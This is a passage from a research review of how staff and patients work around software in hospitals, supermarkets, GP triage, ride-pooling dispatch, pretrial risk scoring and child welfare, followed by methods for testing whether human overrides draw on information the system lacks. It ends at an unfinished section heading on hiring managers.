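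The logs covered four hospitals in December 2005. Nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of 307,698 recorded administrations, and the patient check on 4.2% of 142,203 occasions. An override means that the nurse documented the drug without a confirming scan. The software prompted for a reason each time, and the researchers found explanations in these entries that they had not heard or seen on the wards.

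The 10.3% figure does not count every workaround, because some are logged as successful scans. When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode on a doorframe, the log records a proper check, even though the patient may be in another room. Koppel and colleagues learned of the copies from observation, interviews and meetings, and do not list the logs as a source for them. A hospital that set out to reduce its override rate could even encourage this practice, one of the riskier ones, because it does not register as an override.

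In *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems* (2019), Van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues interviewed and observed 12 team managers in four Dutch supermarkets, compared what the managers did with the written procedures, and identified 29 workarounds to the chain's software. They then surveyed 292 of the chain's team managers to count how many used the workarounds. More than half (163) said they picked a random category when sending a question to the help desk because none of the categories fitted, and 92 said they solved problems by talking instead of using the system.

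A random category is harder to detect than a blank one because it looks like a real choice. A supervisor who counts tickets by category will see demand that does not exist, and a routing model trained on those categories will learn from random labels. The spoken solutions leave no entry to misread. Shift reports were an intermediate case because they left a record, but not in the chain's official application. Instead, 72 managers wrote theirs in Google Drive, where colleagues could read and edit them but head office would not find them through the application.

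The study classified six workarounds as essential to finishing a task, ten as ways to avoid a procedure that managers found slow or difficult, and 13 as harmless. The managers wanted to prevent only one of the 29. This is weak evidence that the other 28 were good for the chain, because the managers were judging their own habits and the researchers did not ask head office or the developers. The survey recruited through a Facebook group and asked whether people used each workaround, not how often.

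The workaround they wanted to prevent fits none of Dana's possible reasons for ringing Tom. Before placing an order, 236 of the managers looked up the product number in a second application. They did not know that the ordering application could do this itself, and its manual did not explain how.

*How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) reports a laboratory study of what people do when information does not fit a form. The laboratory setting allowed the researchers to compare the information people received with what they entered. Fifteen participants, mostly with a computing background, typed records into three small programs for grading exams, registering new employees and signing people up for a conference. Participants tried to deal with all but 22 of the 675 records that did not fit the forms. The dataset lists 920 responses because participants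 often combined several for one record.

Participants changed the data to suit the form, used a field for something it wasn't meant for, explained the problem in a comment box, or dropped part of the data. The researchers scored how much of the original meaning each workaround preserved, and repurposed fields did best. That ranking follows partly from the definitions, since dropping data is bound to lose meaning. It also depends on the reader working out what a repurposed field means. Some participants ticked "fan" for an employee whose record specified air conditioning, and others ticked "allergic" to signal a dietary preference, which a caterer would reasonably take to mean that the guest had an allergy.

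Free-text boxes helped less than one might expect. Participants tended to enter a single phone number in a box with room for several, apparently because they assumed each box was for one number. Dana might likewise leave out her deadline if the box is labelled "describe the fault". Participants could not phone a colleague or walk away, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have bypassed the form.

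Freshworks, which supplies ticketing software, analysed millions of its customers' support interactions from September 2025 to March 2026. Salivio (2026) reports in *Freshworks data shows after-hours IT support gap widens* that 47% of tickets arrived outside standard business hours, and that replies to them usually took at least an hour longer. Staff escalated 6% to 8% of these tickets, the same rate as during the day, and most of the tickets concerned routine matters such as password resets. Freshworks infers that the longer waits are not due to harder problems.

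This evidence comes from Freshworks, a vendor that can use a gap in out-of-hours support to sell automated help. A more basic problem is that ticket data leaves out requests that never became tickets. Freshworks describes workers searching internal chat channels for help in the evening, but its ticket counts can't show how many do so or what they need. The tickets may look routine only because people with harder problems called someone instead.

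### What observation can establish, and which causes are commonest

Interviews and surveys can also miss workarounds, because people do not always report what they do. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals and compared how nurses gave drugs with a map of the official procedure. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw. Others may not have thought of their own solutions as workarounds. Nurses described the same practices both as the mark of an expert and as unsafe, so their explanations may partly reflect a wish to be seen as good nurses.

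Watching people and then asking about what they did avoids much of this problem, but it is a poor way to learn how common workarounds are, because observers can cover only a few sites and may choose ones where the software fits badly. None of these studies measured whether the workarounds did more good than harm. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround could cause but did not compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Given the London overtime, the printers were probably right that strict use of PF2 would slow them down, but no site followed the rules fully, so there was none to compare with.

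Sorting the workarounds by cause takes some judgement, and several have more than one cause. Delay and effort seem to be the most common. In the supermarkets, 20 of the 29 workarounds were routine, deliberate and avoidable, meaning that managers could have followed the procedure but preferred not to. Effort was also a large part of the problem for the printers, because logging a small job could take as many keystrokes as logging a huge one.

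Missing categories are the next most common reason for workarounds. The help-desk menu lacked categories that people needed, and PF2 had no way to record shared work. Private advantage is clearest among the system administrators, who wanted to keep late tickets from counting against their team. Missing authority is rarer, but Michelle ran into this when she asked Joan to correct her phone number and learned that only another department could change it.

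Facts that the software could not receive are harder to count, because people seldom mention them unless an observer asks. Joan's recollection is the best example. Most of the other workarounds in these studies could be resolved without a human expert. A language model that accepted a plain description of the job could save the printers much of their typing and let supermarket managers skip the menu. But it would have no access to what Joan remembered unless she mentioned it, and she remembered it only in the middle of the call.

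## Field studies of automated triage, dispatch and risk scoring

Ticketing software mostly sorts faults and paperwork, but triage, dispatch and risk-scoring software sorts people. It affects how soon a patient sees a doctor, which way a shared van goes, and whether a judge reads a recommendation to keep someone in jail. The people affected, or the staff who deal with them, often supply the data, so they have both a reason and an opportunity to shape the record as well as to avoid the software.

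### Three English practices and two kinds of form

Brenman and colleagues spent about 600 hours over 15 months observing three general practices, and did 45 interviews with staff and 20 with patients. Their most useful method was to follow individual requests. Team members sat at two or three points along a request's route, such as the front desk and the room upstairs where a doctor read the requests, and recorded what they saw in a shared document as it happened. This let them compare what a patient said at the desk with what reached the doctor.

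| Practice | How requests came in | Who usually decided | What a patient could do at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro (inner city, about 16,000 patients) | GP Linx for everything | A triage doctor | Ask a receptionist to fill in the online form |
| Green Park (semi-rural, about 15,000) | E-doc at first, then GP Linx | A triage doctor | Tell a receptionist, who wrote up the request for the doctor |
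| Red Brick (urban, about 30,000) | E-doc, phone or front desk | A receptionist, with a doctor for complex or uncertain cases | Negotiate an appointment on the spot |

GP Linx and E-doc are pseudonyms for two commercial products. GP Linx gives patients text boxes and sends what they write to a doctor's inbox. E-doc is the questionnaire whose red flags can send a patient to an emergency department. The Green Park practice gave up E-doc because its length frustrated patients and staff. One triage doctor was also glad to be rid of the risk information it generated automatically. Other staff had worried that without the red flags, people might contact the practice about problems that belonged in an emergency department.

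Fixed questions can miss whatever their designers did not think to ask. Free text avoids this, but someone has to read it. A triage doctor at Metro could handle more than 300 requests a day, which over ten hours would allow less than two minutes for each. Although Metro was the most digital of the three practices, its doctors relied on conversation for difficult requests. They talked in the practice's kitchens, and Metro later turned unused waiting-room space into a shared triage room. A supervisor reading GP Linx would probably see only the decisions that came out of these conversations.

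### What patients wrote and how doctors read it

One patient filled every box of the GP Linx form with "I NEED TO SEE SOMEONE". The doctor could tell that she wanted a face-to-face appointment, but she gave no medical reason for one. Other patients used phrases they had learned, such as "complex patient", or attached photographs chosen to make the same point.

The doctors tried to work out why patients wrote such messages. When a patient described vomiting blood in graphic detail, one doctor took it as "testing the boundaries" of whether a doctor would call back. The doctor knew how patients tended to use the form and may well have been right, but vomiting blood can be an emergency, so a wrong guess could seriously harm the patient.

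This is hard to stop once it starts. Suppose that in one month 20 patients write "severe mental illness" because they have one, and 30 who don't have one write it because they have heard that it works. A doctor who can't tell them apart must either treat all 50 as urgent or make some of the 20 wait. Those who wait then have a reason to write something stronger next time. A supervisor who counted the phrase would also conclude that the practice had 50 such patients instead of 20.

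A conversation would often sort this out, but patients could not reply online unless the doctor allowed it, so some sent emails. This worried staff because email was not linked to the patient's record and somebody had to copy each request across by hand. One older woman avoided E-doc by using several phone lines to get through the 8 a.m. queue. She said that with E-doc, somebody reads the form and "tells you whether you're worth it". Another patient was afraid of getting lost in the website. These workarounds were caused by effort and distrust, and they do not show that the form lacked a medically important fact.

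Doctors sometimes preferred to know less. A parent who suspected that her child had autism asked for an assessment through E-doc, and the doctor texted her advice to go through the school first. He told the researchers that it was much harder to turn down such a case when facing someone in distress, and that "the distance can be helpful". If the school was the right route, the form helped him make a sound decision quickly. It also prevented him from noticing things he might have seen in person. Deployers who want to give an AI intermediary more information about people's distress should expect some staff to disagree that this would improve decisions.

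### Going to the desk

At Red Brick, where receptionists made most decisions at the front desk, an older man repeated a care coordinator's name until staff fetched her. She arranged an immediate appointment and follow-up with his usual doctor and a social prescriber, who helps patients with non-medical problems. Brenman and colleagues point out that a request like his might never have reached a remote triage system.

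At Metro and Green Park, staff entered requests into the digital system even when the patient was standing in front of them, so negotiation usually began after a doctor had decided. The man who objected to a telephone appointment got his way partly because of lucky timing and partly because a receptionist was willing to run upstairs. Brenman and colleagues note that all three practices were well staffed and used to digital systems. A practice under more strain might not have a receptionist free to do this.

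Doctors at Green Park debated how easy access should be, and some favoured in-person appointments because they thought people who really needed help would make the trip. Effort is sometimes good evidence of need, but a healthy person with a free afternoon can make the trip more easily than someone who is housebound or can't leave work.

### Other practices, and what happens after redirection

Two other studies reach similar conclusions, but they are not independent confirmation, because the three practices came from the same larger research project. *Remote care in UK general practice* (Greenhalgh, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) reported the project's first findings, from 127 interviews about 11 practices. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* (Payne, Dakin and colleagues, 2024) followed 12 practices in England, Scotland and Wales for 28 months.

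Payne and colleagues found that triage software could err in either direction. Some algorithms were so cautious that they classified patients as emergencies when the patients knew they were not. Serious symptoms such as acute chest pain were occasionally queued for the next working day because patients did not recognise what they were describing. Patients with several problems usually had to submit several requests and see several people, even though one doctor could have dealt with the problems together. When a practice outsourced triage to a call centre, patients could be booked with the wrong clinician because the staff there lacked local knowledge, such as which nurse gave babies their injections.

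Patients also left out some facts because they did not know those facts mattered. Several practices had begun to review long-term conditions by phone or web form. Patients with asthma might not report a cough or breathlessness because they thought both were normal with the disease. Nurses feared that remote reviews of heart failure were missing patients who were getting worse, since in person a nurse would normally notice swollen ankles or how slowly someone walked in. The study did not check how many cases the reviews missed, but a form could be complete and accurate as far as the patient knew and still omit the most important sign.

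*Bugbears in the Waiting Room* (Pope, Driessen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent comparison. The researchers spent four to eight weeks in each of eight other English practices and interviewed 70 staff and 74 patients. Phone menus typically had eight or nine options and could take two to four minutes to hear. Asking for a doctor's appointment was never the first option. Experienced patients set several alarms to call at exactly 8 a.m. On busy days, appointments could run out within 10 to 15 minutes.

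Receptionists made refusals less unpleasant by tapping at the keyboard, sighing at the screen and telling the patient that there was "nothing left on the system". Pope and colleagues call this "bureaucratic distancing". Patients became less hostile, and some sighed along. But people, not the software, had made the reasonable decision to hold some slots back for emergencies and for groups such as young children and people at the end of life. A patient who blamed the computer would be complaining about the wrong thing, and the receptionist had no disagreement with the software to record as an override.

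Receptionists also redirected patients to pharmacists, physiotherapists and other services. This took patients out of the queue, but sometimes only for a few hours, because pharmacists could send them back to the practice the same day. A practice that counted each redirection as a resolved request would make the same mistake as a company that relies on its deflection rate.

The English ESTEEM trial, described in *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*, recruited 21,000 patients who asked for same-day appointments at 42 practices. It compared usual care with telephone triage by a doctor or by a nurse using decision software. Both kinds of triage increased the number of contacts patients had with primary care over the next 28 days, though some increase was likely because the count includes the triage call itself. Only 12% of patients in the nurse group had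 just one contact, so nurse triage seldom settled the matter in a single call.

### Telephone triage with a person at the keyboard

Pope, Halford and colleagues (2013), in *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care*, spent nearly 500 hours watching staff use a telephone triage program. They compared its use in an ambulance service's emergency line, an out-of-hours doctors' service and a new phone line for urgent care. The call handler talks to the patient and clicks on answers to the questions the program displays. The program then recommends a course of action, such as an ambulance or self-care. Ambulance call handlers needed no clinical background and had 12 days of training.

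The software let these handlers rephrase questions, prompted them to probe for detail and had space for free text. When a caller gave a vague answer, the handler had to decide which on-screen option it matched. Handlers therefore exercised much of their discretion before the algorithm processed the answer, as with the housing survey in Los Angeles, and a record of their clicks would not show the caller's wording.

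Staff could also pass a call on to a clinician. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* describes how the software behind the NHS's urgent care line presents questions until it reaches a symptom that it cannot safely rule out. The call handlers are not clinicians, but they work alongside clinicians who can advise them and sometimes take over. This is a simple form of deferral that happens while the caller is still on the line.

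Nurses have more freedom. At NHS 24, the Scottish telephone service, nurses using the same software made different decisions. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007) investigated whether this was because some were more cautious than others. *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status* reports that nurses in the ESTEEM trial had to open their software for every call but did not have to follow its advice. A log showing that they had opened it every time would prove that they had complied with the rule, but not how far the software had influenced them.

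Attitudes also depended on what staff wanted from the software. Ambulance managers welcomed it because the older system usually sent an ambulance to everyone who called, and they hoped to keep more people out of hospital safely. Call handlers trusted it because clinicians had helped to design it. In the general practices, by contrast, much of the opposition came from patients. People who receive a decision may experience the same kind of software very differently from the staff who use it to justify that decision.

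### Dispatch that works as intended

Most of the problems described so far came from something the system lacked. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that arose even when the software worked as intended. It studies Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service operated by Hyundai Motor Group, which uses AI to match passengers, set the order of stops and update the route during the trip. A detour to pick up another passenger may be the best choice overall, but it makes the people already on board late, and they complain to the driver, who did not choose the route.

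The 16 drivers described four ways of handling this. They tried to predict trouble, for example by watching a passenger's face in the mirror when a detour appeared on the screen. They apologised for delays they had not caused. They explained decisions without knowing how the system had made them, and one would say the route was "the most efficient" overall. Sometimes they changed how they carried out a decision, by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near the official stop. One driver admitted to speeding to make up lost time.

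A log could show that a van had left its route or stopped early without showing that a passenger had asked the driver to do so, and a manager might reasonably read the entry as disobedience. Sohn and colleagues infer this from interviews with drivers and did not compare the drivers' accounts with Shucle's logs, so it is plausible but unmeasured. The apologies and explanations would leave even less of a record. If they worked, the passenger might give the ride a good rating, and the company could conclude that passengers didn't mind detours.

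Such deviations do not always correct an error by the AI. The dispatch system might have accounted for a passenger's hurry and still have chosen the detour because other people were waiting. A driver who takes a shortcut for the passenger on board may make someone else late, and speeding puts people outside the van at risk. Drivers also had a personal interest in pleasing passengers, whose ratings counted towards the drivers' evaluations. Still, the drivers' behaviour shows that passengers cared about things the company's measure of efficiency left out, such as whether anybody had explained the delay.

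### Changing a score by changing what goes into it

American courts often use a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the process, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail and enters facts such as employment and history of drug abuse. The software adds up points, converts the total into a risk level, and combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. A judge makes the final decision.

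Officers may override the recommendation if they give a written reason, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases. Riley found several other ways staff could affect the outcome, which differ in what a supervisor could later detect.

| What staff do | What the record is likely to contain |
|---|---|
| Enter a formal override | The changed recommendation and a written reason |
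| Leave the recommendation alone but describe special circumstances to the court | The description, with no override to count |
| Rescore an item such as drug history | A score that looks like any other |
| Fail to offer the defendant an interview | No score, and perhaps a note that the defendant refused |

One officer said that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, "I will go back and play with it" to see whether a different answer changed the result. Usually it did not. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

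Scores also varied when nobody meant to change them. Two officers at the same agency gave Riley different definitions of employment. One counted any job of 20 hours a week, taxed or not, while the other required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Identical defendants could get different scores depending on who interviewed them, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. Missed interviews may be a more serious problem. Pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff reported refusals to avoid having to arrange interviews, and a public defender said that courts held a note about non-cooperation against the defendant.

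The limit on overrides makes the override rate hard to interpret. Suppose an officer disagrees with 50 of 200 recommendations. The guideline permits 30 overrides, so the officer may handle the other 20 by writing comments or rescoring an item. The supervisor sees an override rate of 15%, although the officer disagreed with 25% of the recommendations.

Officers overrode the score for different reasons, which a count of overrides would not show. One recommended detention for homeless people who used heroin every day because she thought they might die if released. The score predicted whether people would be arrested again or miss a court date, so she was pursuing a different aim rather than correcting an error. Another recommended against bond in rape cases so that nobody could blame the agency if the person offended again, reasoning, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

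Kentucky has tried to limit discretion by calculating scores centrally and using a tool that needs no interview. But its officers also write reports for judges, which leave plenty of room to make a defendant seem a good or bad candidate for release. Stricter rules at one stage moved discretion to another, which is close to what Pääkkönen and colleagues predicted.

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found even heavier adjustment of scores at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin. Over two years they observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Caseworkers had to complete a 104-item assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Its designers meant it to help people discuss what a child needed, but the state had since begun to use the scores to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate foster parents'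 pay.

CANS covers the child's behaviour over the previous 30 days. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. The staff knew this was coming, but the assessment had no place for a future need, so they raised the scores in advance. Only the form's design kept them from recording what they knew, which may make this the clearest example in these field studies of a workaround based on private information.

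Staff also raised scores to get foster parents higher payments. Basic payments were low and good foster homes were scarce, so a higher payment could stop a child from having to move again. Some foster parents expected the rate they had received for a previous child, such as $1,500, and pressed case managers to match it. Saxena and Guha call all this "repair work" rather than gaming, because caseworkers were trying to make the system serve families. A programme director also denied that it was gaming. "Repair work" fits the case of the child who became ill at the holidays, but it is too generous a term for raising a score to match a foster parent's usual rate.

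Both kinds of adjustment corrupted the data. Children went to therapy they did not need, at a cost to an underfunded service, and payments for some children kept rising. A model trained on these scores would reflect partly children's needs and partly the local price of foster care. The payment rule made matters worse, because a foster parent who helped a child improve would receive less at the next assessment. A therapist also pointed out that behaviour can temporarily get worse when therapy starts to work, which the scores would show as a decline.

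The same agency had built another tool, 7ei, which staff liked much better. Teams met to score each case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the support available to carers. They tracked how the scores changed, and the software linked the scores to written case notes, which gave managers some of the context that CANS left out. But the agency had also paid for training and regular meetings, so the time staff had to talk may explain their preference as much as the tool does. Neither study can show whether staff adjustments led to better decisions, because that would require data on what happened afterwards.

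### The case for a single queue

Scarcity is an argument against keeping many informal routes open, even though these studies may seem to favour them. If a practice has 20 urgent appointments and a patient gets one by pleading at the desk, somebody else goes without, and nobody at the desk sees that person. A doctor with every request in one list can at least compare them. Metro's partners defended GP Linx on these grounds. They accepted that many patients missed the old walk-in session but insisted that the new system was broader, fairer and faster overall.

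The older routes were hardly fair. Ringing at 8 a.m. favours people who know the system and are free at that hour. A personal contact helps only those who have one. Another patient with limited English, whose language none of the staff spoke, would have had no name to repeat. Most of the patients Brenman and colleagues spoke to went to great lengths to avoid looking like timewasters, so those who push are unlikely to be representative of those in need. A staff member at another practice told Greenhalgh and colleagues that the people who want to see a doctor are rarely the ones who need to. That is surely an exaggeration, but it explains why meeting every demand could leave less for patients who ask for little.

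Discretion also brings unfairness, as with the two definitions of employment in Virginia. A common rule treats everybody the same and gives a supervisor something to check. Written requests also suit some people better. Payne and colleagues found that some patients with hearing impairments welcomed them. A form can also spare a patient from describing symptoms at a desk in front of neighbours.

The main weakness of this argument is that a single queue is only as fair as the information used to rank patients. Payne and colleagues found that patients with good health knowledge and digital skills gamed the web forms to get what they wanted, which left fewer appointments for everyone else. So patients can push ahead within the queue as well as by going around it. Other patients could not read the form, shared a phone with their family or had nowhere private to fill it in. Staff at practices that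 relied heavily on digital gatekeeping told Greenhalgh and colleagues about near misses in which patients had given up or gone to an emergency department instead. These patients were typically elderly and had several illnesses, and their departure would have made the queue look shorter and more orderly.

Red Brick complicates both positions because it kept the most open front desk, yet patients who used the desk or the phone waited much longer than those who applied online. Brenman and colleagues warn that keeping in-person access could widen inequality at practices too busy to treat both routes alike. An open desk helps people who can't use the form only if it leads to the same appointments on the same terms.

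There is little evidence to settle the matter. *Access systems in general practice* (Eccles, Bryce and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 studies of how patients get appointments. In 28, the system was meant to manage demand or improve efficiency. Only six looked at how particular groups of patients used the system, and none made that its main question. Pope and colleagues saw no systematic pattern by age or ethnicity in who was offered an appointment in their eight practices, though observation could easily miss a moderate difference. A proper test would check whether the side-door patients were sicker than the patients they displaced, and none of these studies did that.

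On balance, the argument for one shared pool of appointments is strong, because scarce slots are easier to allocate fairly when somebody can see all the requests for them. The argument for requiring every patient to ask in the same way is much weaker, because a practice can accept requests by form, phone or conversation and still rank them together, provided that staff record them carefully. Green Park's receptionists tried to do this with their own template, which kept more of the patient's story than an online form would have.

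### How much of this was AI

Of the systems in these studies, only Shucle's dispatch software clearly used AI. GP Linx passed text to a doctor, and E-doc followed preset rules. The NHS telephone software was an expert system, a program that applies written rules drawn from specialist knowledge. Researchers once regarded expert systems as a leading form of AI, but these programs have little in common with today's language models. Virginia's risk score added up points. Saxena and Guha discuss CANS as part of the debate about AI, but they define an algorithm broadly enough to include any calculation that turns data into an output.

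A language model would remove some of the problems described here. It could accept several complaints in one message, recognise that chest pain should not wait until tomorrow, and ask the patient who wrote in capitals what was wrong. It would read the three-hundredth request as carefully as the first. With access to the medical record, it could also check a claim of severe mental illness, which a doctor with two minutes per request may not have time to do.

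Other problems would remain. Appointments would be just as scarce, so patients would still have a reason to exaggerate. They might find it easier to learn what works, because many practices could use the same model, and a phrase that succeeded at one would probably succeed at the others. A better risk model would still depend on an officer's idea of what counts as a job.

Shucle provides the most direct evidence about AI, and that evidence depends on having a driver in the van. The drivers made the system's decisions easier to accept by apologising, explaining and sometimes departing from the plan. If a company removed the drivers, detours would still annoy passengers, but no driver would be there to notice or respond. The company might then first learn of the problem when passengers complained or stopped using the service.

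## Outcome data: when people who overrode a system were right

Field researchers can watch a caseworker raise a child's score, but they seldom learn whether this helped the child. Some organisations record what the software recommended, what a person did instead and what happened next, so researchers can check whether the override was right. The results are mixed. Child-welfare staff caught many of a faulty program's mistakes, while hiring managers who often went against a job test chose worse recruits. Emergency doctors were less accurate than a simple score, although they apparently knew things about their patients that the score left out.

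### How to test for private information

A person can know something that a system doesn't and still make poor decisions overall, so comparing how often each is right can fail to reveal that knowledge. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such knowledge that works even when the system is more accurate.

Let X be everything the system receives about a case, Y the outcome, and Ŷ the person's decision, treated as a prediction of Y. If the person has no useful information beyond X, then among cases with the same X, the decision should be unrelated to the outcome (written Y ⊥ Ŷ | X). If Ŷ still predicts Y among those cases, the person was probably using information the system didn't receive.

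Suppose two patients look identical to the system. A doctor admits one, who later needs emergency treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would create two errors. One such pair could be luck. But if doctors had only X to go on, then across many pairs a swap should remove errors about as often as it adds them. The test checks this as follows:

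1. Pair up cases whose X is identical, or as close as possible, using each case only once.
2. Count the errors in the decisions that people actually made.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing many times, for example 1,000, to get 1,000 shuffled sets of decisions.
5. Work out what share of the shuffled sets have fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random. If the share is tiny, luck is an unlikely explanation for how well people did.

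Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but eventually the only cases left to pair differ in X. A doctor might then treat two paired patients differently because of information the system also had.

### Doctors who were less accurate but knew more

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if the patient had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% met this definition.

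The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers for 1,000 such patients.

| Rule | Admitted | Sent home but needed admission | Admitted without needing it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 860 | 4 | 440 | 0.55 |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 800 | 8 | 390 | 0.60 |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 400 | 110 | 90 | 0.79 |

Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. A threshold of 7 is much more accurate than the doctors, but it would send home about 110 patients who needed a bed, compared with the doctors' four. Few hospitals would accept that trade. A threshold of 1, which is within the range that guidelines recommend, is a fairer comparison. It is still somewhat more accurate than the doctors and misses only a few more patients.

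The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond those inputs, the 44 affected pairs should have split about evenly, and the chance of swaps adding errors in at least 42 of them would have been about 1 in 18 billion.

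Both results can be true because overall accuracy depends heavily on how many patients doctors admit, and they admitted far more than needed it. The paired test isn't affected by that general caution, since it depends only on which of two identical-looking patients the doctors sent home, and they nearly always chose well when the choice mattered. Alur and colleagues show with a simple model that this can happen to any expert. Suppose an outcome depends on two factors, and an algorithm measures one of them exactly. An expert who knows only whether each factor is high or low, and who judges inconsistently, can make worse predictions than the algorithm while still knowing something about the factor the algorithm doesn't measure.

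These results call for some caution because the patients in a pair were identical only on the score's inputs, where haemoglobin is sorted into bands and the pulse is reduced to a yes-or-no item. A doctor who reacted to an alarming pulse could therefore seem to have private information even if the hospital's computer held the exact reading. The researchers report similar results with other definitions of the inputs.

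A more serious problem is that admission can affect the outcome. An admitted patient may receive a treatment that they would have recovered without at home. This would make doctors look well informed even if they had chosen at random. The problem is smaller at these hospitals because a separate specialist usually decided on treatment and the data included readmissions, but it may still explain part of the 42-to-2 split.

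The test also can't show that a fact must stay private. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and the score doesn't include them. A doctor can ask about them, but a form could collect the same information. A negative result may also mean little when the sample is small. With only 100 pairs from the same hospitals, swaps added errors in five and removed them in one, which falls just short of the usual standard of significance. A small office could get a negative result and wrongly conclude that its staff add no value.

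### Combining the two judgements

If doctors know something that the score leaves out, a hospital should in principle do better by using both. But it is hard to tell which patients a doctor's opinion helps with. A sample of 2,893 of these patients had 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, and most combinations had only a few patients.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore grouped patients more loosely. They looked for groups within which no decision tree with at most three levels of questions could usefully tell patients apart. Within each group, the covariance between any such tree's prediction and the outcome is close to zero. This gave them seven groups, and in each they predicted the outcome from the doctor's decision alone.

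They prove that this reduces the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping, compared with any algorithm in the family. For example, suppose half the patients in a group need admission and doctors admit half of them. Of those admitted, 70% need it, compared with 30% of those sent home. Without the doctors' decisions, the best prediction is 50% for every patient, with a squared error of 0.25. With them, the prediction becomes 70% for admitted patients and 30% for the rest, and the error falls to 0.21. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the formula gives the same improvement of 0.04.

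The real improvement was much smaller. On 724 patients the researchers set aside for checking, the doctors' decisions reduced the error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which could easily be chance. This fits the paired test, in which the doctors' choice mattered for only 44 pairs in 1,000, so their information can be real but make little difference for the average patient.

It may be more useful to ask for a doctor's judgement only where it helps. For each of seven patient groups, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the doctor decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One of these automates 86% of decisions and leaves only one group to doctors. In 1,000 patients with the same 42% rate of need, it would avoid roughly 135 unnecessary admissions but send home about ten more patients who needed a bed. Alur and colleagues warn that it falls short of the 99% sensitivity expected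 under guidelines. They also chose the policy and measured its performance on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

People can also improve on an algorithm's answers when they have no extra information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, neither side was clearly better. But on 148 X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms answered "collapsed", while the radiologists could partly tell the collapsed lungs from the others. Both sides had the same X-rays, so this is a limit of the algorithms' reasoning, and a better model could remove it.

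The paper says the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these images, but that depends on using a correlation that gives no credit for answering "yes" every time. The published rates imply that 42 of the 148 lungs were not collapsed, so each algorithm made 42 errors by always answering "yes". The radiologists made about 41, 51 and 41 errors, because they correctly cleared some patients but missed some collapsed lungs. Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist would therefore have barely improved accuracy. As in the emergency departments, the human opinion was more useful as extra evidence than as the final decision.

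### A child-welfare score that went wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff notice when a system is wrong. The county's hotline receives reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses public records to score each report's risk from 1 to 20. It later discovered that the tool had misread some records, often treating a family's history as zero when it was not. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the ones they should have seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

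Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but afterwards their choices followed the risk score more closely. Even so, among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they were more likely to investigate those whose score should have been higher. They investigated almost 60% of these, compared with about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the reports that had been scored too low and for 15% of the others.

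Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest reports as mandatory to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66% of all the reports with this mark and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting false alarms. They hardly corrected overestimates at lower scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged the staff against the recalculated score, which is the score the tool would have given without the fault. That score could also be wrong about a child. The social workers' decisions are better evidence because they came after a visit, but they exist only for families that staff chose to investigate. The study is still good evidence that people can catch a system's errors in real work, because nobody had told the staff that the scores were faulty.

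Much of what the staff knew was not exclusive to them. They had heard the call, but they could also read the correct history in the county's own database. They had learned to look up histories there before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether this experience mattered, and whether staff who joined later and had always had a score to look at would do as well.

### Hiring managers who ignored a test

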